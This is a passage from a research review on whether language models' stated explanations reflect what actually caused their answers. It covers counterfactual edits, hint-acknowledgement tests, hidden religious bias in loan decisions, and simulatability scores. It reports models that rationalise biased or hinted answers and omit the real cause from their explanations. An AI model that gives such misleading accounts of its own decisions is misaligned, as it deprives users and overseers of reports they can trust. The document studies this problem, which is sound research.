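The experiment also lacks a control needed to test the third premise. A fact about the director's death may work better than a sentence about football, but so might the names of the director's parents, which the model's explanation did not mention. If any relevant fact works equally well, the choice doesn't depend on the particular fact in the explanation.

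Adding a date of death to a question about who died later can change which answer is right, so a model that switches may be using the new evidence sensibly, whatever it objected to before. Rastogi could check this for only four of the 59 switches on date questions, and one of them went to an option that the new date had made correct. In the first part, the odds ratio was higher for other items (5.33) than for date questions (2.25), so this explanation cannot account for the whole effect. It could still apply to questions about films and their directors, which make up most of the date questions.

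**A second decision.** Llama saw each version of the question in a fresh prompt, without its earlier answer or reason. The experiment therefore shows what affects a new decision about a changed text. Llama may have passed over *The Hole in the Wall* at first because the title didn't match the question, then switched because the new sentence was the only clear statement about a director's death that it picked up. Its stated reason would then correctly predict the switch without having caused the rejection. Experiments on choice blindness found that people, too, can defend choices they never made.

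*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes a related point about hiring. Even if a rejected applicant would have got the job with a higher score on a personality test, other changes might have had the same result. The counterfactual about the score therefore doesn't show that the score was the reason for the rejection.

By Lipton's standard, a reason for choosing one option rather than another should also name a difference between them. Rastogi does not check whether the chosen option's profile contains the fact missing from the rival's. If both profiles lack it, its absence cannot by itself explain the choice.

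A failed repair is no easier to interpret. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. If someone edits out the headlights, the model can reasonably still answer "car". Similarly, a model may have had three objections to a film and mentioned only one, in which case its explanation would be incomplete but not false.

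### Similar tests on larger models

No published study appears to have repeated Rastogi's experiment, on small models or large ones. Several have tested stated reasons in other ways.

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) comes closest to testing the stated reason for a rejection. In the study, models including GPT-5-mini chose between two options, each rated low, medium or high on four qualities. When the options were drugs, the qualities were efficacy, safety, durability and how well patients keep to the treatment. Each option was better than the other on at least one quality. The model named its choice and the quality that had mattered most.

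Freedman and Toni then worked out which quality had mattered most from the model's choices on 400 other problems. They fitted this formula:

log-odds of choosing A = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄

Each d is A's lead over B on one quality, and each β is that quality's weight, fitted to the model's earlier choices. The quality that most supports an option is the one with the largest product βd in that option's favour. The formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, but the quality with the largest product matched the model's stated reason only 61.0% of the time.

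In 314 cases where the quality the model named as its reason differed from the one inferred from its earlier choices, Freedman and Toni edited the options to be equal on one of those qualities. Equalising the named quality changed the choice in 30.6% of cases, compared with 59.6% for the inferred quality. The stated reasons were somewhat informative, but the model's past behaviour was a better guide to what would change its choice. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) likewise compares the factors that explanations imply were influential with the factors that actually were.

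This design compares the stated reason with another relevant one, a control that Rastogi's design lacks. It is less suited to close decisions, where two qualities may matter almost equally. The named and inferred qualities differed in 42.0% of cases in the closest quarter, compared with 11.0% in the quarter with the clearest winner.

Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, asked larger models (GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) to decide whether to inspect a safety report before launching a product, and then to explain their decision. Inspection often meant losing points, and models that skipped it usually argued that it wasn't worth the loss.

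Tafveez took cases where a model had skipped the report and made inspection free. The model then chose to inspect in 91% to 100% of them. Explanations often cited probability, but raising the stated chance of a problem to 70% had much less effect. It changed 9% to 30% of decisions for three of the models and 66% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models' stated reasoning about cost therefore matched their choices much better than their stated reasoning about risk.

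These effects are far larger than Rastogi's, but the two experiments are hard to compare. Tafveez selected cases where the edit could matter and did not include a matched irrelevant edit. Making inspection free also changes which decision is sensible, so a model might switch even if cost was not its original reason.

Other researchers ask the model itself to write the edit. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten Llama and Qwen models change a text just enough to reverse their own answer, then answer again. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. If the same is true of rejections, tests on small models may underestimate what larger ones can do. But every task had only two possible answers, so the study doesn't show whether the trend holds for a list of six films.

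An edit can also succeed simply because it is very large. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models, including o3 and GPT-4.1, what edits would have changed their predictions. When asked what would make a house expensive, o3 often gave it the maximum size and number of rooms. Such an edit would change almost any prediction, so it reveals little about why the original house wasn't predicted to be expensive. On predictions about people's incomes, the models' edits worked 97% of the time when any edit would do and 36% when they had to find the smallest one. Unlike Kalyvas and colleagues, they found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success.

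Ding and colleagues edited pictures to change something a model had cited in its explanation, such as the strings of a racket, then checked whether the model's new answer and explanation fitted the edited picture. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60 out of 1. The researchers treat a failure as evidence against an explanation, but they say a pass means only that the test found no problem, because it cannot reveal the model's internal process.

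### What a decisive version would need

The most useful addition to Rastogi's experiment would be a sentence stating a different fact that the rival also lacks. For *The Hole in the Wall*, it might name the director's parents. That sentence would be as relevant to the film as a date of death and could be as fluent, but the model had not given the missing names as a reason for the rejection. If the date still won, the model's choice of reason would carry some information.

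The inserted fact should also leave the right answer unchanged. For a question about who died later, the date inserted for the rejected option could be earlier than the date for the chosen one. If the model still switched to the rejected option, the evidence would not justify the switch.

Rastogi also proposes a comparison that includes an option already stating the fact. The current checks exclude such options. If the model really requires a date of death, an edit elsewhere that draws attention to dates should move the model towards that option. If only the place of the edit matters, the edit should not have this effect. Rastogi estimates that this version would take less than an hour on one graphics processor.

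The number of questions needed is a bigger obstacle. In the first part, 1,204 attempted questions yielded only 32 items in which the two sentences had different effects for the named rival. At that rate, a test with 300 such items would need more than 11,000 questions. The test should also include larger models from several developers and enough volunteered rejections to analyse separately.

Even then, the model would be making a new decision. To study the original decision, a researcher can introduce a known cause for it and check whether the model reports that cause. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) edits a model's reasoning to include a reason for leaving someone such as Einstein off a list, and finds that models sometimes invent a different reason for the omission.

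A researcher can also keep the options the same and vary the model's reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples the reasoning that leads to a decision about a CV and measures how particular sentences affect the outcome. One of the sentences that most helped the applicant was a reminder that the decision was only about whether to offer an interview. The same method could show whether Llama was less likely to choose *The Hole in the Wall* in the film question when its reasoning mentioned the missing death. The model would have to write out its reasoning before choosing, which may itself change the choice.

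## What explanations leave out

Testing the reasons in a model's explanation cannot reveal a cause that the explanation leaves out. To find such a cause, a researcher has to plant or guess one, check that it changes the choice, and then check whether the explanation mentions it.

### The answer is always (A)

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed models a few solved multiple-choice questions before each new one, a common way to demonstrate a task. They ordered the options in these examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then wrote out their reasoning on the new question and answered it.

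The pattern was not evidence about the answer to the new question. *BeHonest* (2024) reused the set-up with 1,928 questions from 13 reasoning tasks. It left out every question whose correct answer was (A), so a model that followed the pattern and chose (A) was always wrong.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that when every earlier answer had been (A), GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose (A) too. The models' reasoning justified the choice on other grounds and did not mention the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, but Turpin and colleagues also tested other biases, such as a user suggesting an answer, so the (A) pattern alone may have lowered it by less.

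A model's reasoning can shift to support the answer a prompt favours. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) gives a later example, in which GPT-3.5 made opposite arguments about the effects of an oil spill, neither of which looks odd on its own. With a neutral prompt, it reasoned that spills reduce the nutrients available to plants, which supported option A. With a prompt that favoured B, it reasoned that oil breaks down and increases those nutrients.

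Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds of bias and read 1,040 answers that followed one of them. Most of the nine kinds were never mentioned in the reasoning. Even when a user had openly suggested the answer, GPT-3.5 mentioned the suggestion only 4% of the time.

In these experiments, the model gave its reasoning before its answer, so the answer may have depended on the reasoning. But the reasoning doesn't show why the model argued for that option.

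### Hints to reasoning models

Reasoning models write out their working at much greater length, which gives them more room to mention such influences. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested two of them by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%, according to Barez and colleagues.

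In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. One presented that answer as the opinion of a Stanford professor, another as the model's own choice in an earlier conversation, and a third as information from unauthorised access to the answer key.

When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. They acknowledged the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

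DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its result in the Anthropic study. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The method of judging makes a large difference, since a second method of classifying the same responses gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. These percentages are therefore more useful for comparing hints or models within one study than for estimating how often models generally acknowledge what influenced them.

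A reader who sees only the final reply learns much less than one who also sees the working. Young searched both for words such as "professor", which appeared on average in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, the hint appeared in 93.0% of the workings and none of the replies. A dataset that stores only the reply would miss a cause that appeared in the working.

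### Unfaithful or incomplete

An explanation that leaves out a hint may still describe part of what produced the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Every explanation is incomplete, because no short text can describe everything that happens inside a large network.

Researchers tested three small open models and selected cases where the reasoning did not mention the hint that led to the answer. When they replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one setting. The reasoning had therefore contributed to some of these answers, even though it omitted the hint.

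They also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from Gemma-3-4B mentioned the professor was close to 90%, which they take as a sign that the model was selecting what to include. For the other two models, the chance stayed below 50%. When the hint was a line of metadata or a black square beside an option, extra samples hardly raised the chance that any response mentioned it.

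The 90% figure is less reassuring for someone who reads only one explanation. If every response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would include at least one mention 89% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁶ = 0.89

The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful explanations is still useful. Suppose the frisbee model prefers the last option but would not choose "roof" even if it came last, because the model also uses what it knows about the game. An explanation that mentions only the game is then incomplete. If the model would choose whatever came last, the same explanation is unfaithful, because nothing in it affected the choice.

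### The same debts, a different decision

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that they had not planted as hints and did not know in advance. They had a language model read 30 sample applications for a job, a loan or a university place and propose details that might affect the decision. For each detail, the model then wrote two versions of many applications, one with the detail and one without it or with its opposite.

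The researchers looked for details that shifted decisions in one direction. They called a detail an unverbalised bias if the reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the two versions led to different decisions. They used "bias" for any systematic effect, whether or not it was unfair.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved one loan application and rejected another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its explanation for the rejection was that the applicant's debts were too great a concern relative to income. Its explanation for the approval was that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation cited religion.

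The debts were real, and a lender could reasonably object to them. But both applications had the same debts, so by Lipton's standard the debts cannot explain why the model rejected one application rather than approving it. A reader would need to see both applications to notice this.

Across 2,500 applications, Claude approved the version that gave the applicant a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. The effect is small, and religion made no difference for most applicants, but many people would still be affected if a large lender used the model.

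Arcuschin and colleagues found effects that the explanations did not mention in all seven models they tested, though not on every task. Every gender effect favoured women and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. They caution that other differences between the versions may have influenced the direction of these effects. Their method can find only the details that a language model proposes.

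A model can also contradict itself on unaltered questions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes answer "yes" to both and give a coherent argument each time.

### Adding a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler three-step test that adds a word to the question. In the previous section's experiment, the added text supplied something that the model had called missing, whereas this test does not start from the model's explanation.

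1. Insert a word or short phrase into the input.
2. Check whether the model's answer changes.
3. If it does, check whether the new explanation contains any of the inserted words. If not, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In one example, a model is given a text saying that a man in a black suit is playing an instrument, and has to judge the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answers that the text neither supports nor contradicts the statement, because not all men are tall. When the statement is changed to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model labels it a contradiction, which is sensible because the suit is black. But its explanation is "A man is not a tall person", which is false and does not mention the colour.

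Atanasova and colleagues trained versions of T5 to answer and explain, and a separate model to find words that would change the answers when inserted. They also tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs. For 49% to 59% of CoS-E questions, depending on the version of T5, they found an insertion that changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation.

The researchers tried many insertions on each question, and trying more would probably have raised these figures, so they don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. An inserted word may also affect the answer indirectly, by making the model give more weight to another part of the text. Atanasova and colleagues accept this possibility but think the explanation should still mention the word.

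### Repeating the question

A model can always pass the insertion test by copying the whole question into its explanation, because the copy will include the inserted word. Readers couldn't tell from that explanation which words mattered.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) closed this loophole in *The Probabilities Also Matter* by checking whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They also measured how far each word moves the probabilities, instead of only whether it changes the answer. If only a changed answer counts, a word that raises an option from 49% to 51% could be treated as important, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% would not.

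Their measure of influence is the total variation distance:

I = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

P(x) is the probability of option x before the insertion, Q(x) is its probability afterwards, and the sum runs over all options. The example record for the frisbee question gave "park" a probability of 0.46 and "air" 0.31. If asking about a "muddy" frisbee moves these to 0.66 and 0.11 and leaves the other three options unchanged, then I = ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20. The insertion test would not count this word, because the model still chooses "park".

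The score, which Siegel and colleagues call the Correlational Counterfactual Test, is the correlation between influence and mentions:

CCT = Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)² × Σ(Mᵢ − M̄)²]

Mᵢ is 1 if the explanation mentions inserted word i and 0 if it doesn't. Ī and M̄ are averages over all the insertions. The maximum score is 1, and a score of 0 means that mentions give no information about influence.

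The table applies both tests to four invented insertions and three ways of explaining the same choices.

| Word added before "frisbee" | Chosen option | Influence | Selective explanations | Haphazard explanations | Explanations that repeat the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airborne | air | 0.60 | mention it | mention it | mention it |
| wayward | tree | 0.40 | mention it | omit it | mention it |
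| muddy | park | 0.20 | omit it | omit it | mention it |
| red | park | 0.00 | omit it | mention it | mention it |
| **Insertion test** | | | 2 out of 2 | 1 out of 2 | 2 out of 2 |
| **CCT** | | | 0.89 | 0 | undefined |

The average influence is 0.30, so the four words differ from it by 0.30, 0.10, −0.10 and −0.30. For the selective explanations, M̄ is 0.5 and the mentions differ from it by 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The numerator is 0.40 and the denominator is √(0.20 × 1), or about 0.447, so the result is 0.89.

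Explanations that repeat the question get a perfect score on the insertion test, but their score on the second test is undefined because M never varies, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. If a model occasionally dropped a random word when repeating the question, its expected score on the second test would be about zero.

Siegel and colleagues ran both tests on Llama 2 models, using ECQA and two other datasets. When the largest model answered first and then explained, its ECQA explanations omitted 24.1% of the words that had changed an answer, its lowest share on any of the three datasets. But its correlation on ECQA was only 0.083, compared with 0.411 on a dataset of sentence pairs like the one about the suit. The ECQA explanations mentioned most of the influential words because they mentioned most words, whether influential or not.

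The human explanations probably contributed to this. Siegel and colleagues put 20 ECQA examples in each prompt, and the models imitated them. ECQA's annotators had to discuss every option, so their paragraphs are long and reuse much of the question. Covering every option helps a reader understand why "air" is the best answer, but it makes a model's imitation less informative about what influenced the model's own answer.

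### Length and model size

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, extended the tests to 75 models from 13 families, most of them open. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs and asked for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive".

In one example, a man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building, and Qwen2.5-72B had to decide whether the man was outdoors. It answered that the text wasn't enough to tell, since he could be sweeping inside. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the probability of that answer fell from 99.8% to 6.1%. The model now explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, although the sweeping was in the original text too. Its explanation did not mention the building.

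Asking the same model for concise explanations appeared to make it more faithful, as measured by the correlation, but this is partly because of how the correlation is calculated. Most random words have little effect (on one dataset, only 1.4% changed Qwen's answer), so a long explanation is more likely to mention a word that had no effect, which lowers the correlation.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 inserted words change the answer. A model's short explanations mention 40% of those 20 words and 5% of the other 980, while its long ones mention 90% and 55%. The two rates differ by 35 percentage points in both cases, but the correlation between mentioning a word and the word changing the answer is 0.21 for the short explanations and 0.10 for the long ones. Someone looking for a hidden influence might still prefer the long explanations, because they mention 18 of the 20 words instead of 8.

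Siegel and colleagues therefore propose another score, F-AUROC, which combines the results for all the requested explanation lengths. It measures how well mentions in the explanations separate the words that changed the answer from those that did not, and it doesn't depend on how rare the influential words are. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

Within each family, larger models scored higher. Models that answered more questions correctly also tended to score higher on every measure. But Young found almost no relation between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints (R² = 0.07, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The results are compatible because Young compared 12 models from different families and used hints that a model might have reason not to mention.

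Larger models may not be better at reporting their own decisions, however. Siegel and colleagues point out that on common-sense questions, an accurate model may decide for the same reasons a person would give. A human-sounding explanation would then be faithful even if the model had no insight into its own process. Sounding human would not make an explanation faithful when the real cause is one that people would disapprove of, such as an applicant's religion.

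### Choosing without the question

A model may choose an answer partly because of something in the options themselves. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) asked 12 models to answer 1,000 questions from each of three tests, showing them only the options.

Every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 answered 55.7% of questions correctly on ARC, a school science test where guessing would get about 25% right. Reasoning before answering improved accuracy in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, and longer reasoning added little.

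The researchers then read 180 reasoning traces from three models on ARC. They found five strategies:

- recalling a fact that makes one option true
- eliminating options that are false
- noticing a pattern, such as three options that are non-renewable resources
- guessing the missing question and answering it
- using a superficial cue, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number

When models guessed the question and chose the correct answer, their guess matched the meaning of the original question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when they chose wrongly. Balepur and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training, though none of the guesses reproduced the original wording.

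In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose between a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question. The question asked which would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The model chose the right answer, the engine, because it was the only option that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was now the right answer, the model picked the glass bottle as the odd one out.

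These traces may not be faithful either. They passed some basic checks. In one, GPT-5 predicted the model's choice from its trace more than 90% of the time. That shows that the trace supports the choice, but not that it describes what caused the choice. Balepur and colleagues treat the traces as soft evidence.

A model that can answer without the question may still use the question when it has one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) makes this point about its own results, which include 51% accuracy on a ten-option picture test without the pictures or the questions. Accuracy on the school and college tests was also much higher with the questions than without them, so the options cannot have been the only influence.

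But the shortcut would be hard to spot in an explanation. Given the question, Gemini could choose the engine because it is the odd one out, then give the correct and plausible explanation that burning fuel releases heat, without mentioning kitchens.

### A defect in every rejected option

An omitted cause is especially easy to miss when a model explains its rejections, because almost any option has some defect and a request for reasons against each one prompts the model to find it. The frisbee model that always picks the last option can reject "outside" as vague, a roof because the game stops there, a tree because it traps the disc, and a park because it is there whether or not anyone is playing. The model's preference for the last position produced all four rejections, even though they look like separate judgements.

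Position can also count against a particular option. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the right answer among positions A to D and found that some models tended to avoid D. Suppose "air" is at D and such a model chooses "park". When asked why it rejected "air", it answers that a frisbee in play is sometimes in a player's hand. If "air" moves to B and the model then chooses it, that remark is still true but no longer prevents the choice.

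*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test that moves the correct answer through every position. To study a rejection, a researcher should instead move the rejected option and ask for an explanation each time the model's choice changes. If the model cites a decisive fault in "air" when it is option D but none when it is option B, the stated fault was not enough to produce the rejection.

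Shuffling the options does not remove every hidden influence. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions that models can answer from the options alone, points out that models can still recognise an option's content when the order changes. For example, a car engine is the odd one out among kitchen items wherever it appears in the list. To test for this influence, a researcher has to change the other options, such as by replacing the kitchen items with car parts.

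Irrelevant wording can have a similar effect. Chua and colleagues added remarks to prompts, for example that option B begins with L, the twelfth letter of the alphabet, and warned GPT-3.5 that the remarks might be irrelevant. The model still chose the wrong option named in the remark 14 percentage points more often than it did without the remark. In the answers they read, the reasoning contained no mention of the remark's influence. An explanation could therefore list a true defect in each rejected option and still omit the remark's effect on the choice.

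The correlational test could be adapted to rejections. A researcher would insert words into the question, measure how much each one changes the probability of "roof", and check whether the reason against "roof" mentions the words that changed it most. This would work only if the reasons were short and selective. A prompt asking for a thorough case against every option encourages the model to mention everything, as the ECQA examples did.

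## Whether explanations help predict a model's behaviour

A test for omissions checks whether an explanation mentions one particular influence. A broader test checks whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next.

The frisbee model always picks the last option. It has picked "air", and an observer has to guess its answer when the same options appear in a new order, with "roof" at the end. The explanation "'Air' was the last option" would lead the observer to guess "roof", which is correct. The explanation about the official rules, which sounded much better, would lead the observer to guess "air" again and be wrong.

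How useful the test is depends on how the question is changed. If the second question had been about a boomerang in flight, with "air" still at the end, the observer would probably have guessed "air" from either explanation and been right both times.

### Scoring the guesses

Simulatability is how well an observer who has read an explanation can predict the model's answers to other inputs. Researchers usually measure it in five steps.

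1. They ask the model a question and collect its answer and its explanation.
2. They change the question and record the model's new answer.
3. They show an observer the original question, the original answer and the changed question, and ask what the model's new answer will be.
4. They ask for the same prediction again, this time with the explanation.
5. They compare both predictions with what the model did.

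The observer is usually another language model, because a study may need many thousands of predictions. The third step matters because an observer can often guess the new answer without any explanation. Changing the question matters too, because explanations in ordinary language can leak the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns of this, and many human rationales also leak the answer. The leak helps the observer little if it already knows the first answer and has to predict the second.

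*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer predicts 100 new answers and gets 70 right without explanations and 79 right with them. The normalised gain is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, which means the observer made 30% fewer mistakes with the explanations. This is a net figure, as the explanations might have corrected 12 predictions and made 3 others wrong. A score of 1 means the observer got every prediction right with the explanations, and a negative score means the observer did better without them.

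### Eighteen models

The researchers applied this measure to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 7,000 pairs of questions. Each question had two possible answers. Most questions described a person and asked, for example, whether the person had heart disease or would soon leave their job. The second question in each pair described another case from the same data that differed in at most two details, such as age and blood pressure. Five models acted as observers.

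Explanations helped the observers predict the behaviour of all 18 models. They raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models. The normalised gain also depended on the subject, averaging 42.8% on questions about diabetes and 6.0% on moral dilemmas.

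No observer could have scored 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. The researchers estimated the highest possible score for two models. For Qwen3-32B it was 77.8%, but the measured score was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100% had some other cause.

The averages also include some very misleading explanations. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers guessed wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car could go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing a principle of "not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Its explanation gave a real difference between the options, as a good contrastive explanation should, but that difference had not determined the choice.

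### Borrowed explanations

An explanation can help an observer predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model made its decision. For example, a sensible paragraph about a patient's heart shows which symptoms matter, and most capable models will use the same ones. To see how much of the gain came from this kind of help, the researchers took the top three models in each family and replaced each of their explanations with one from a model in a different family that had given the same original answer.

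| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

A model's own explanation was more useful in every family, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged access to how they decide, which means they have information that an outsider could not get from their answers. Some of the advantage could come from the private reasoning that reasoning models produce before they answer, but the Gemma models, which produce none, also had a small advantage.

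However, borrowed explanations kept between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of what the observers learned was therefore about heart disease or job satisfaction, or about how language models in general treat such questions.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no privileged access in a different test, reported in *Would this change your answer?* They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each model learned from examples of its own behaviour and, in a separate run, from examples of the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The two findings are compatible, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from writing an explanation, and these are small models. But together they suggest that any privileged access is slight.

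### Less encouraging results

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* builds on *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which reached a more negative conclusion. The earlier study also asked observers to predict a model's answers to related questions, and let them decline if the explanation gave them no basis for a prediction. It scored explanations on generality (whether they apply beyond the original question) and precision (whether the resulting predictions are right). According to Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, the study found that explanations often failed to give observers an accurate picture of how the model would behave on similar inputs.

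This is consistent with the later result, because precision does not compare the observer's predictions with guesses made without the explanation. In the example with 100 predictions, the explanations removed 30% of the mistakes, but the observer still got 21 answers wrong. That is an improvement, but it is still too many errors for someone who needs to rely on the predictions.

Some of the earlier questions may also have been unfair. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gives the example of a model that compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea to explain why the hummingbird is heavier. An observer must then predict the model's answer to a changed question, whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. This requires knowing what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which no reasonable explanation about hummingbirds would mention.

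The form of the explanation also makes a large difference. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave three small open models 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single Wikipedia passage. GPT-5-mini was the observer. Some explanations were the model's own, and others came from a program that altered parts of the passage, measured the effect on the answer, and reported the part that affected it most.

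| What the observer read | Gain in correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's reasoning before its answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's explanation after its answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

This complicates building a dataset of self-explanations. Asking for the answer first keeps the request for reasons from affecting the choice, but here the resulting explanations were of little use to the observer. A plain statement of which sentence had mattered helped the observer several times as much.

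However, a model's reasoning can help an observer predict its answer simply by helping to answer the question. In one example, the changed question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, although the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The observer first guessed a date. After reading in the model's reasoning that the passage did not mention the Eastern office, the observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer. That reasoning nearly answers the changed question, so it would help predict how any careful reader would respond. Llama's reasoning raised the accuracy of predictions about Llama by 24.0 points, and about the other two models by an average of 18.2 points.

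### Words that point the other way

Patil compared explanations with evidence from outside the model. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative, labelled 7,458 news articles by topic, and classified 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies. It explained each label. Patil then trained simple classifiers on the same kinds of text. These classifiers give every word a weight for or against each label, which shows which words in a text support a label and which contradict it.

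For each text, Patil took up to five words that most strongly supported DeepSeek-R1's label and up to five that most strongly contradicted it, then counted how many of each appeared in the model's explanation. When the model labelled a film review correctly, its explanation included 27.7% of the supporting words and 13.0% of the contradicting ones. When the label was wrong, the figures were 21.2% and 19.8%. The other two datasets showed the same pattern, which Patil calls support-contra asymmetry.

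Whether DeepSeek-R1 argued against itself when it was wrong depends on what the contradicting words contradict. One part of the paper defines them relative to "the predicted label", while a more detailed part defines them relative to the label that the simple classifier predicted. Suppose a review is positive, the classifier gets it right, and DeepSeek-R1 calls it negative because the reviewer found one scene boring. "Boring" contradicts the classifier's label but supports DeepSeek-R1's. Under the more detailed definition, explanations of wrong answers may contain more contradicting words simply because they coherently defend an answer that differs from the classifier's.

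On either definition, the classifier cannot show whether an explanation is faithful. Its weights reflect which words tend to go with which label, but DeepSeek-R1 may have based its label on something else. For example, it might have labelled a review based on the last paragraph, then mentioned "boring" because people use words like that to justify a negative verdict. Patil accepts that the method does not measure faithfulness.

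Patil did check that the words had some effect on DeepSeek-R1. It labelled 87.7% of the news articles correctly when contradicting words were removed, and 85.4% when random words were removed. Such words therefore matter on average, but a particular explanation may still cite words that didn't.

### A narrator who knows only the choice

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) raises an objection that applies to much of this evidence. The paper is about models that explain human decisions, such as which of two gambles a person will take. Wang distinguishes between predicting a choice, writing a plausible reason for it, and explaining it. A system could do the first two with one component that predicts the choice and another that is given the choice and makes up a reason. If the made-up reasons are as convincing and as useful for further predictions as real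 explanations, then neither quality shows that a reason explains the decision.

Wang's argument also applies to models that explain their own answers, though Wang does not discuss them. A narrator who knew only that a model had picked "air" could write that a frisbee in play spends much of its time in flight. An observer could use that explanation to predict the answers of almost any model that knows what a frisbee is. A model that answers first and explains afterwards is in much the same position as the narrator.

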